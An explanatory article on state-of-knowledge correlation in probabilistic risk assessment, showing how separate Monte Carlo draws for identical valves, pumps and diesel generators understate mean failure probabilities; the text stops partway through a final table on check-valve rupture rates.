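# State-of-knowledge correlation: when identical components share one uncertain failure rate

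## How risk calculations handle failure rates that are not known exactly

State-of-knowledge correlation is a dependence between estimates of several failure rates that rest on the same information. It arises in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses the probabilities of contributing events to calculate how often a system such as a nuclear power plant will reach a bad outcome. A plant may have dozens of valves of one type, and engineers usually estimate how often such a valve fails from a single pool of records. If those records happen to contain unusually few failures, the estimate is too low for every valve. Treating the estimates as independent therefore understates the average risk of any system that fails only when several of the valves fail together.

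PRA developed in the nuclear industry. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), dates the general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and the first comprehensive plant study to 1975. Contrary to the prevailing view, that study found that a break in a small pipe could matter more to risk than the large break that plants were designed to withstand. The space industry adopted PRA more slowly. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

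*Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014) counts one core damage accident in American reactors, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years, which gives a rate of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This calculation treats every reactor, before and after the accident, as interchangeable, although the industry changed its equipment, training and rules in response. By the same method, four assassinations in 211 years would give a modern US president a 1.9% chance of being killed each year. PRA avoids this problem by using failure records for components such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to provide data.

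### From a fault tree to a product of probabilities

A small emergency cooling system might have one tank feeding two parallel pipes, each with a motor-operated valve that stays shut until an emergency. Either valve passes enough water when open, so the second is needed only if the first sticks.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the bad outcome, called the top event, and works down through its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes the two main types of junction, or gate. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In the cooling system, the top event is "no water reaches the reactor". An OR gate below it joins "the tank is empty" to "neither valve opens", and an AND gate below "neither valve opens" joins "valve A fails to open" to "valve B fails to open".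 The analyst stops there because data exist for these failures. The smallest failures in the model are called basic events.

The next step is to reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event. The cooling system has two minimal cut sets, the empty tank alone and the two valve failures together. An empty tank plus a stuck valve A would also leave the reactor without water, but that pair is not minimal because the empty tank is enough by itself. Reducing a real tree requires a computer. Vesely and colleagues mention one with 299 basic events and 324 gates that produced more than 64 million cut sets.

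A minimal cut set causes the top event only if every event in it occurs, so the program multiplies the probabilities of those events. Suppose valves A and B each fail to open once in a thousand demands. Valve B then fails on one in a thousand of the occasions when valve A fails, so both fail on one demand in a million. The program then adds the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. The sum slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but Vesely and colleagues put the error at generally under 10% as long as the total stays below 0.1.

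In a model of a whole plant, each cut set also contains the event that starts the accident, such as a loss of outside electric power. This event has a frequency per year instead of a probability, so the sum over the cut sets is also a frequency. For damage to the reactor core, this sum is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that valve A's failure does not change the chance that valve B fails. Vesely and colleagues warn that this is the best case, and that the true probability of a cut set with two or more components may be quite a bit higher. The familiar reason is common-cause failure, such as when a technician adjusts both valves wrongly and both stick. Analysts handle this by including the shared cause separately in the model. But even after they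 include every shared cause they can think of, a second dependence remains because of how they estimated the failure rates.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if the analyst knew that the failure probability of this type of valve was exactly 0.001, nobody could say whether valve A will open today. That uncertainty is due to chance and is called aleatory. In practice, the analyst also does not know whether the probability is 0.001 or 0.003. This second uncertainty, called epistemic, is ignorance about a fixed quantity. NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture, distinguishes the two by whether more information can reduce them. A longer test record would narrow the range of plausible failure probabilities, but it would not settle whether valve A opens on a particular morning.

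Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or as lack of knowledge depends partly on the question being asked. The lecture's example is a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on the local copper content and the shape of the flaw. These conditions vary by chance if the weld is picked at random, but for one particular weld they are facts that could in principle be measured. For valves and pumps, the settled convention is to treat individual failures as chance and the underlying failure rate as a fixed number that the analyst does not know.

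Real records show how uncertain a failure probability can be. The same lecture reports 3 failures in 713 trials across the industry for valves opened by a small explosive charge, which gives an estimate of 0.0042. If the true probability were only 0.002, 713 trials would still produce three or more failures about one time in six. If it were 0.008, they would produce three or fewer about equally often. The data therefore fit values that differ by a factor of four. Emergency diesel generators had 214 failures in 75,452 trials, which gives a far narrower plausible range.

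A state-of-knowledge distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of the failure rate according to how plausible the analyst considers each one. The valve type has one true failure probability, and the spread of the distribution reflects the analyst's uncertainty about it. For important basic events, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) accepts distributions obtained by Bayesian updating, which revises an earlier distribution using new data, or by structured expert judgement.

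Two quantities summarise the distribution. If X is the uncertain failure probability and f(x) its density, the mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability:

E(X) = ∫ x f(x) dx

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures spread:

Var(X) = E[(X − E(X))²]

Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. This distribution suits failure rates because they cannot be negative and people tend to know them only to within some factor. Analysts usually measure its spread by the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. For example, a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.001 and an error factor of 5 has a median near 0.0006, a 95th percentile near 0.003 and a variance of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The mean is higher than the median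 because the distribution has a long tail of high values, and the gap widens as the error factor grows.

Sometimes the uncertain quantity is a rate per hour instead of a probability per demand. If a standby valve fails at a rate of λ per hour and the staff test it every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the probability of finding the valve failed at a random moment is about λT/2. With λ at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every 720 hours, this is about 0.001. The probability is proportional to λ, so it has the same relative uncertainty as λ.

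### Point estimates and Monte Carlo trials

Analysts can get a single figure for the system from uncertain inputs in two ways. The quicker way is to put the mean of each input into the model and calculate once, which gives the point estimate. With a mean of 0.001 for each valve, the point estimate for the pair is 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. This figure does not reflect how wide the distributions are, and Collier and Reistle (2024) caution in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* that relying on it alone can create a false sense of precision.

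The longer way is to carry the whole distributions through the model. The standard tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different inputs. Each repetition is a trial. For the cooling system, one trial runs as follows:

1. The program draws random values from the state-of-knowledge distributions of the uncertain inputs. For a valve it might draw 0.0004.
2. It assigns a drawn value to each basic event.
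3. It multiplies the values within each minimal cut set and adds up the cut sets.
4. It stores the result, which is one possible value of the system's failure probability.

In each trial, the program assigns a new set of exact values to the failure probabilities and calculates how reliable the system would be if those values were correct. It does not simulate individual valves opening or sticking. After thousands of trials, the results form a distribution. Its mean is the propagated mean, and its 5th and 95th percentiles show how uncertain the answer is.

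The number of trials matters because the average of a small sample depends partly on chance. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results (the square root of their variance) and n is the number of trials. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many trials. Collier and Reistle sampled a single lognormal event with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. The average was off by 21.5% after 20 samples, 3.0% after 1,000, and 1.0% after 20,000.

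The point estimate and the propagated mean agree for a simple sum of inputs, apart from this sampling noise, but may differ for a product. Deng (2018) notes that in practice the two are usually about the same when the program ignores the correlation between components. An analyst who leaves the correlation out of both calculations and uses the simulation to check the point estimate will usually find that they agree, which makes the omission easy to overlook.

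### Why the mean matters to a regulator

The mean is an odd basis for a rule, and the NRC concedes that it has no everyday intuitive meaning. In the NRC's own illustration, a plant's core damage frequency has a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and its 95th at 10⁻⁴. The median is 10⁻⁵, so the error factor is 10. The mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twenty times the most likely value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. It sits at the 76th percentile, so the analyst thinks the true frequency is probably lower than the mean.

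The mean's advantages are mostly practical. A single number is easy to compare with a limit, and the mean, unlike the median, rises when the distribution's upper tail gets longer, so it reflects some of the uncertainty. Probability theory also supports using the mean. If a valve's failure probability is either 0.0005 or 0.0015, and the analyst considers both equally likely, then the probability that the valve fails on the next demand, given everything the analyst knows, is the mean, 0.001. The NRC considered judging plants on two figures, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, before it settled on the mean alone, and its acceptance guidelines now call for mean values.

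Many plants are close enough to the limits for the accuracy of the mean to matter. Apostolakis charted estimates for 61 American reactor units against an objective of 10⁻⁴ core damage accidents per reactor-year. The average was 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, about half the objective, and the range marked on the chart ran from 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If a plant's calculated mean were near that average but understated by a factor of a little over two, the correct mean would exceed the objective. The regulator also weighs safety margins and backup layers of protection, but an error of that size could change a decision.

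The mean from a Monte Carlo calculation can depend on whether each trial draws one failure probability for identical components or a separate one for each. Suppose valves A and B are of the same type, and the analyst has estimated both from the same records and assumed that they share one true failure probability. Each trial should then draw one value and use it for both valves. Drawing 0.0004 for valve A and 0.002 for valve B would contradict that assumption. The valves still have separate basic events in the fault tree, and once the failure probability is fixed, whether A sticks does not change the probability that B sticks. In one published example, the choice between one draw and two changes the mean by a factor of about 2.7.

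## Two valves in parallel: how the error was identified in 1981

The factor of 2.7 comes from data in "Pitfalls in risk calculations", which George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan published in *Reliability Engineering* in 1981. Drouin and colleagues credit the paper with describing the correlation, and they apply its data to two motor-operated valves in parallel, the same arrangement as in the small cooling system. Engineers in 1975 used the name "failure-rate coupling" for something very close to this correlation. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* called it the "epistemic correlation" in 2009, and the 2017 revision changed the name to "state-of-knowledge correlation".

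### What the Reactor Safety Study did in 1975

Before 1981, the Reactor Safety Study, the comprehensive plant study of 1975, had already done the calculation both with a separate failure rate for each component and with one rate shared by similar components. NRC's *Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains where the failure rates came from, and the next appendix, on common-mode failures, describes the two kinds of run. In the normal runs, the program drew every component's failure rate independently. For the coupled runs, the analysts sorted the hardware in each system into classes, such as all relays, all pumps or all motor-operated valves. In each trial, the program drew one value per class and gave it to every member. Drouin and colleagues recommend essentially the same procedure four decades later.

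The main reason for coupling in 1975 was physical. Relays from one production batch, for example, may share a manufacturing defect that makes them all fail more often than the average relay. In the study's example, two relays in parallel each normally fail once in a thousand demands, so both fail together once in a million. If a defect raises both rates to one in a hundred, both fail together once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often. Coupling also covers the opposite case, in which unusually good maintenance lowers all the rates together. The analysts did not couple human errors or maintenance downtime. They had already included shared human errors in the model as separate events.

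The appendix mentions the other reason only in a parenthesis: using the coupled values gave added protection against "biases and correlations resulting from non-independent estimation of the component data". This is the state-of-knowledge correlation, described six years before Apostolakis and Kaplan's paper.

Coupling made little difference to the results. The study reported each system's failure probability as a median with a 90% range, and coupling generally widened the range but barely changed the median. For the two redundant legs of a boiling-water reactor's containment spray system, the upper bound rose by a factor of about 1.9 and the median did not change. The NRC analysts explained that single failures, maintenance and human error dominated most systems, so combinations of like components mattered less. They kept the coupled values for systems where the wider range could affect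 later calculations.

Using the median also hid part of the effect. If a valve's failure probability has a lognormal distribution, the median for a pair of valves is the square of the median for one, whether the program draws one value for both valves or a separate value for each. The number of draws does change the spread around that median, and therefore the mean, which is sensitive to the long upper tail. Most of the study's 90% ranges for failure rates spanned one to two orders of magnitude. For lognormal distributions that wide, drawing separate values understates the mean for a pair of identical components by a factor of about 1.6 to 7.

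So the study used the right sampling procedure but treated the result as a wider band around a nearly unchanged value. Its authors thought that including the coupling in the system probability would require a more detailed model and more detailed data. Calculating the mean for a pair requires neither, because the variance of the analyst's existing distribution is enough to account for the coupling.

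Whether the normal runs were mistaken depends on what the distributions stood for. The study's results were meant to apply to a population of 100 reactors, so its distributions covered real variation between plants as well as uncertainty about the data. The analysts added that a reader could also treat them as Bayesian priors, which are statements of what was known before new evidence. If a distribution expresses ignorance about one common failure rate, each trial should use one draw for both valves. If it describes variation between plants, two valves in the same plant should still share a value. Separate draws are right only for differences between individual valves, and the size of those differences is disputed.

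### Why the mean is too low

Let X be the uncertain failure probability that valves A and B share, and let T be the probability that both fail on the same demand. If the true value of X is x, each valve fails with probability x and both fail with probability x². The analyst does not know x, so the mean of T is the average of x² over the state-of-knowledge distribution:

E(T) = E(X²)

To compare this with the point estimate, expand the definition of the variance:

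Var(X) = E[(X − E(X))²] = E(X²) − 2E(X)E(X) + E(X)² = E(X²) − E(X)²

Rearranging gives the mean for the pair:

E(T) = E(X)² + Var(X)

Now suppose the program draws separate values X₁ and X₂ from the same distribution. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

E(X₁X₂) = E(X₁)E(X₂) = E(X)²

The calculation with separate draws therefore leaves out exactly Var(X). A variance is never negative, so the calculation underestimates the risk for a pair of identical components unless the analyst knows the failure probability exactly. The correct mean is (1 + Var(X)/E(X)²) times the uncorrected one.

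A case with only two possible values shows why drawing separately for each valve underestimates the risk. Suppose the failure probability of this valve type is either 0.0005 or 0.0015, with equal chances. If the program draws one value per trial and uses it for both valves, half the trials give 0.0005² = 0.25 × 10⁻⁶ and the other half give 0.0015² = 2.25 × 10⁻⁶. The average is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. If it draws separately for each valve, both get the high value in a quarter of the trials and the low value in another quarter. In the remaining half, one valve gets each value, which gives 0.0005 × 0.0015 = 0.75 × 10⁻⁶. The average falls to 1.00 × 10⁻⁶.

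Those mixed trials contradict the assumption that the valves share one failure probability. They replace equal numbers of high and low trials, and the average drops because a high trial contributes nine times as much to it as a low one.

### The 1981 data

Apostolakis and Kaplan's data consist of three averages over the state-of-knowledge distribution:

- E(X) = 1.5 × 10⁻³
- E(X²) = 6.0 × 10⁻⁶
- E(X⁴) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹

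A lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.0015 and an error factor of 5 reproduces all three almost exactly. Its median is about 0.0009 and its 95th percentile is just under 0.005. This much uncertainty is ordinary for a component failure rate, and many of the ranges in the 1975 study are wider.

The square of the mean is 2.25 × 10⁻⁶, so the variance of X is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ − 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.75 × 10⁻⁶. Separate draws for the two valves leave out this variance, which is larger than the squared mean they keep. The mean probability that both valves fail is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ with one shared draw, about 2.7 times the 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ given by separate draws.

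The spread changes far more. The variance of T is the mean of T² minus the square of the mean of T. With a shared value, T² is X⁴, so

Var(T) = E(X⁴) − E(X²)² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ − 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹

With separate values, T² is X₁²X₂², whose mean is E(X²)², so

Var(T) = E(X²)² − E(X)⁴ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ − 5.1 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹

The first variance is about 51 times the second, so the first standard deviation is about 7 times the second. In the table below, the means and variances come from the 1981 data, and the medians and percentiles come from the matching lognormal distribution.

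| Probability that both valves fail | One shared draw | Two separate draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Mean | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| 95th percentile | 22 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 |
| Variance | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 51 |

The factor of 51 is less trustworthy than the factor of 2.7 because it depends heavily on the extreme tail of the distribution. Under the matching lognormal, half of E(X⁴) comes from failure probabilities above about 0.04, which have a chance of roughly one in 22,000. Ordinary valve records could not confirm or rule out a tail that thin. A simulation with a few thousand trials would probably never draw from it, and would then give a much smaller variance. The mean also depends on the tail, but less so, since half of E(X²) comes from values above about 0.006, which have a chance of roughly one in 40.

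Separate draws can understate the spread even when they get the mean right. Suppose the two valves are in series on one pipe, so that either one blocks the flow if it sticks. Each failure is then a minimal cut set by itself, and the probability of a blockage is close to the sum of the two failure probabilities. The mean of this sum is 2E(X), or 0.003, under both methods. With a shared value the sum is 2X, which has a variance of 4Var(X), while separate values give a variance of only 2Var(X). Drouin and colleagues note more generally that uncertainty may be underestimated even if the correlated events are in different cut sets.

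A factor of 2.7 in the mean was not shocking by the standards of the time. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document*, published in 1984, considered it unsurprising for two analysts' estimates of core-melt frequency to differ by a factor of three or more, even if they agreed on the data and the modelling assumptions. It also raised the question of whether analysts had been applying statistical techniques properly in PRAs, particularly when assigning distributions from limited data. Disagreements between analysts can go in either direction and may partly cancel across many studies, but the error from separate draws does not cancel, because it lowers the mean of every cut set that contains two like components.

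### The error as a failure to update

The same result follows from the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both happen:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

This rule is exact. An analyst who multiplies 0.0015 by 0.0015 assumes that the second factor equals the first, meaning that learning of valve A's failure would not change the estimate for valve B. But A's failure is evidence about the failure probability that the two valves share. A failure is more likely if that probability is high, so observing one makes high values more plausible.

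Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The theorem was already part of Kaplan's approach to risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) extended its definition of risk to include uncertainty and described how to use the theorem with it. The calculation for the valves has three steps.

1. Before any failure, the analyst gives each possible value x the weight f(x).
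2. Valve A fails with probability x, so after a failure the weight on x is proportional to x f(x). Dividing by E(X) makes the weights add up to one again, and the updated distribution is x f(x)/E(X).
3. The probability that valve B fails is the mean of the updated distribution:

P(B fails, given that A fails) = ∫ x · [x f(x)/E(X)] dx = E(X²)/E(X)

With the 1981 data, this is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 4.0 × 10⁻³. One failure of valve A raises the estimate for valve B from 1.5 in a thousand to 4 in a thousand. Multiplying by the probability that A fails gives

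1.5 × 10⁻³ × 4.0 × 10⁻³ = 6.0 × 10⁻⁶

which is the same answer as before. The two derivations have to agree, because E(X) × E(X²)/E(X) is simply E(X²). Drawing separate values for identical valves therefore amounts to refusing to learn about one valve from the failure of the other.

With two possible values, the update can be worked out by counting failures. In two million demands on valve A, half with a failure probability of 0.0005 and half with 0.0015, there would be 500 failures at the low value and 1,500 at the high value. Three quarters of the failures come from the high value, so an analyst who learns that valve A failed should raise the probability of the high value from one half to three quarters. The estimate for valve B becomes ¾ × 0.0015 + ¼ × 0.0005 = 0.00125. Multiplying this by valve A's original 0.001 gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the same result as the single draw.

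This matters even though the analyst does the calculation in advance, without seeing valve A fail. The system fails only when A has failed, and in those cases the shared failure probability is likely to be higher than average. The estimate of 0.0015 for valve B is correct on average over all demands, but too low when A is stuck and the plant relies on B.

If valve A opens normally, by contrast, the estimate for B falls only from 0.001500 to about 0.001496, because nearly every demand ends in success whichever value is true. For the same reason, the correlation coefficient between the two valves' outcomes, scored as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, is only about 0.0025. This weak correlation still makes a double failure 2.7 times as likely as it would be under independence, because independent double failures are so rare that even a small number of additional ones is a large relative increase.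 An engineer who saw only the coefficient might reasonably ignore it.

Valve A's failure changes the analyst's estimate for valve B, without affecting valve B itself, only because their shared failure probability is unknown. If the analyst learned that the true probability was exactly 0.002, the estimate for B would be 0.002 whether or not A had stuck. A common-cause failure, by contrast, links the valves physically even when the rates are known.

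The lower figure, 2.25 × 10⁻⁶, understates the mean probability of a double failure, even though it probably exceeds the true probability. The true probability is x², and under the matching lognormal there is about a 69% chance that x² is below 2.25 × 10⁻⁶. The correct mean is also higher than most possible values of x², because the distribution is skewed. Suppose an insurer had to pay $1 million if both valves stuck on the next demand. Under the analyst's own distribution, the expected payout is $6.00. An insurer who drew separate values for the two valves would charge $2.25 and expect to lose $3.75 on each policy, even though most policies would never lead to a payout.

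The gap shrinks as a longer record narrows the state-of-knowledge distribution, because one further failure then changes the estimated rate less. Drouin and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which every component has its own independent data, so putting the means into the model gives the true mean of the result. In practice, any one valve fails too rarely to provide useful statistics, so analysts pool the records.

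## Redundant pumps, diesel generators and isolation valves: when the error is large

The factor of 2.7 applies to one pair of valves with one state-of-knowledge distribution. For other equipment, drawing separate values can understate the mean by a few per cent or by a factor of hundreds. The size of the error depends on how many components in a minimal cut set share the failure rate and how wide that rate's distribution is. Whether the error matters also depends on how else the same components can fail together.

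### The ratio for n components

If a cut set contains n components that share the failure probability X, the mean probability that all of them fail is E(Xⁿ). The point estimate is E(X)ⁿ, and separate draws give the same figure. Both fall short by the factor

Rₙ = E(Xⁿ) / E(X)ⁿ

For two components, this is the 1 + Var(X)/E(X)² from the two-valve derivation. For three or more, it depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail as well as its mean and variance. The gamma and the lognormal are two common shapes.

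The gamma distribution suits rates that analysts estimate by counting failures. Its density is proportional to x^(α−1) e^(−βx), where α is called the shape, and its mean is α/β. Multiplying the density by xⁿ and integrating gives

E(Xⁿ) = α(α + 1)(α + 2) … (α + n − 1) / βⁿ

Dividing by (α/β)ⁿ removes β, which leaves

R₂ = 1 + 1/α

R₃ = (1 + 1/α)(1 + 2/α)

The shape α works roughly like a number of recorded failures. If an analyst starts with a gamma distribution for a failure rate and then observes k failures in t hours, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution, with parameters α + k and β + t. A shape of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to about half a failure of data, and gives an R₂ of 3. Ten more failures would raise the shape to 10.5 and lower R₂ to 1.1. More hours without a failure would lower the mean but leave α, and therefore R₂, unchanged.

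For a lognormal distribution, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of X. Then

E(Xⁿ) = exp(nμ + n²σ²/2)

E(X)ⁿ = exp(nμ + nσ²/2)

Rₙ = exp[n(n − 1)σ²/2]

The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so σ = ln(error factor)/1.645. The n(n − 1)/2 in the exponent is the number of pairs among n components. Each pair multiplies the mean by exp(σ²), so the ratio for three components, which form three pairs, is the cube of the ratio for two.

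| Error factor | σ | Ratio for two components | Ratio for three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 7.1 | 360 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 72 | 370,000 |

The largest ratios in the table are not realistic. No probability can exceed 1, so E(Xⁿ) cannot exceed E(X), and Rₙ cannot exceed 1/E(X)ⁿ⁻¹. For two components with a mean of 0.02, the ratio is at most 50, which is below the 72 in the table. The lognormal distribution can exceed this limit because it gives some weight to values above 1. With a mean of 10⁻⁴ and an error factor of 30, about three quarters of the calculated E(X³) comes from these impossible values. An analyst with uncertainty this wide has to cut the distribution off at 1 or choose a different distribution.

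The choice of distribution matters even for moderate uncertainty. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5 gives a ratio of 3 for two components and 15 for three. A lognormal distribution with an error factor of about 5.6 also gives 3 for two components, but 27 for three. Even if records establish the ratio for two components, the ratio for three may therefore remain uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

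### Pumps and diesel generators

Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, applied gamma distributions from an NRC data collection to two kinds of equipment that plants install in duplicate or triplicate: motor-driven pumps and emergency diesel generators, which supply electricity when outside power is lost. The mean failure rate while running is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a pump and 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for a generator. Each has to run for 24 hours after an accident starts. If the failure rate is λ and the running time is T, the probability of failure is 1 − exp(−λT), or about λT when λT is small.

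| Equipment that must all fail | Shape α | Mean for one | Point estimate for all | True mean for all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 0.5 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 |
| Three pumps | 0.5 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.70 × 10⁻¹² | 4.05 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 |
| Two diesel generators | 2 | 1.89 × 10⁻² | 3.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 |

The pump ratios match the gamma formulas. The diesel generator ratio is 1.47 before rounding, slightly below the formula's 1.5, because 1 − exp(−λT) rises a little more slowly than λT at high failure rates.

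Although the pumps have the higher ratio, the absolute error is more than 4,000 times as large for the diesel generators. Ignoring the correlation underestimates the probability that both components fail by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for two pumps and about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for two generators. A high ratio often accompanies a small absolute error because equipment that rarely fails provides little failure data, which leaves its failure rate more uncertain.

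The table also shows that the error exaggerates the benefit of redundancy. Using point estimates, a third pump makes total failure about 7,200 times less likely. With a shared, uncertain failure rate, it makes total failure only about 1,400 times less likely, because two failures are evidence of a high rate, which makes a third more likely. Both figures assume that nothing except the uncertain rate connects the pumps.

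### Common-cause failure is a different dependence

Pumps and other components can also fail together from one physical or human cause, such as a batch of contaminated oil. This is called a common-cause failure. Drawing one failure rate for both pumps does not account for such failures, because within each trial the pumps still fail independently at that rate.

The model therefore needs a separate basic event for "both pumps fail from a shared cause". Analysts usually estimate its probability by counting how many past failures involved one pump and how many involved two or more. Deng used a method of this kind, the alpha factor model. In the pump example, the inputs imply that about 3.5% of failure events disable both pumps. Each of those events counts as a failure of both, so about 6.7% of any one pump's failures come from a shared cause.

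Let c be this share. For a known failure probability X, the probability of losing both pumps is roughly cX + X². The mean is therefore

cE(X) + E(X²)

The first term needs no correction for shared knowledge, because X appears in it only once. It is also much larger than the second. For Deng's pair of pumps, the common-cause term is 9.28 × 10⁻⁶, about 160 times the corrected probability of two separate failures. Ignoring the state-of-knowledge correlation would lower the total from 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.30 × 10⁻⁶, an error of 0.4%, compared with a factor of three when the model contained only separate failures.

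For three pumps, Deng gives a common-cause figure of 1.65 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the figure for two. This figure includes every shared-cause event that disables at least two of the three pumps, so it is not the probability of losing all three and cannot be compared directly with the 4.05 × 10⁻¹¹ in the table.

The common-cause term hides the correction less well if the equipment is unreliable. Suppose the diesel generators also had a shared-cause portion of 6.7%, a figure borrowed from the pumps for illustration. The common-cause term would be about 1.3 × 10⁻³, and ignoring the correlation would understate the total by about 10%. The generators have half the pumps' ratio, but their separate failures coincide often enough to make up a noticeable part of the total. The relative error is roughly

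(R₂ − 1)E(X) / [c + E(X)]

so the correction is negligible when E(X) is much smaller than c, unless R₂ is very large.

*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from EPRI, the research institute of the American electric utilities, also observes that in plant models generally, common-cause terms tend to add more to the mean than the correlation does. Modelling common-cause failures does not account for the correlation, or vice versa. In its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC warns against confusing the two kinds of group. A common-cause group might contain all the pumps in one system, while a correlation group, the set of basic events that share one sampled value, may contain every pump of that type in the plant.

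The difference matters for a cut set that contains one pump from each of two systems. If the analysts defined common-cause groups only within systems, that cut set has no common-cause term to outweigh the correction. With Deng's figures, its probability would be 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ with separate draws and 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ with a shared draw, so the full factor of three would apply, although to a small probability.

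### Two valves between high and low pressure

EPRI names the simultaneous rupture of isolation valves as a case in which the correlation can be significant. In a pressurised water reactor, the water that cools the core is under high pressure. Some emergency pipes connected to it belong to low-pressure systems and run outside the containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Check valves separate these low-pressure systems from the reactor water. They open when emergency water flows towards the reactor and shut when reactor water pushes back. Many lines have two check valves in series, so either can hold the pressure alone.

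If both valves fail open, reactor water enters piping that is too weak for it. Engineers call this an interfacing-system loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to a study of five American plants, explains why this is dangerous. The low-pressure piping would often break, most likely in a building outside the containment. Pumps would replace the lost water from a storage tank, but the water would escape through the break, so the plant could not collect and reuse it. Once the tank was empty, the core would be damaged unless the operators found another supply. Radioactive material from the damaged core would then have a direct path to the environment. Accidents that bypass the containment in this or a similar way dominated the calculated risk at two of the plants, Surry and Sequoyah.

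A pair of valves shows how large the error can be. Suppose each valve has a mean probability of 10⁻⁴ of rupturing within a year, both are sound at the start of the year, and the analyst uses one lognormal distribution for the uncertain rupture probability of both. The point estimate of the probability that both rupture is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸.

- With an error factor of 10, the true mean is 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 7 times the point estimate.
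- With an error factor of 30, it is 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 72 times the point estimate.

The higher figure depends on a very small part of the distribution. Half of E(X²) comes from rupture probabilities above 0.06 per year, which have about a one in 56,000 chance under the distribution. Almost a tenth comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. A few thousand trials would usually miss this tail, as with the variance in the 1981 example.

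### What the published estimates multiplied

Actual risk studies included combinations of failures other than two ruptures. *The Probability of Intersystem LOCA* (Rubin, 1980) used two failure rates for check valves from the Reactor Safety Study. The first, 2.6 × 10⁻³ per year, was for a valve that failed to close properly and let through a large flow, which the study called a leak. The second, 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, was for a rupture of the valve's disc. Operators would notice two leaking valves when they pressurised the reactor, so Rubin counted only a leak combined with a rupture, and two ruptures.

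The first failure can go unnoticed because the second valve still holds the pressure. The longer the plant runs without a leak test, the more likely it is that one valve has already failed. If L is the leak rate, R the rupture rate and T the number of years between tests, the average yearly frequency of the accident at one pair of valves is

(LR + R²)T

This gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year with no test in a 40-year plant life, and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year with a test every year. In a preface, Rubin warned that these values have significant error bands and recommended using them mainly to compare arrangements. *Interfacing Systems LOCA at BWRs* (Chu, Stoyanov and Fitzpatrick, 1986) reports that reactors with operating licences in February 1980 had to test such valves periodically or monitor them continuously.

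Rubin multiplied single values, so the calculation makes no allowance for shared uncertainty. But only R² contains the same rate twice. The leak rate and the rupture rate describe different failures, and an analyst may have separate evidence for each. The combination of a leak and a rupture makes up 97% of Rubin's total. If the analyst treats 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ as the mean of a lognormal distribution, correcting the R² term changes the result for yearly tests as follows:

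| Error factor for the rupture rate | Accident frequency per year | Increase over Rubin's figure |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | none |
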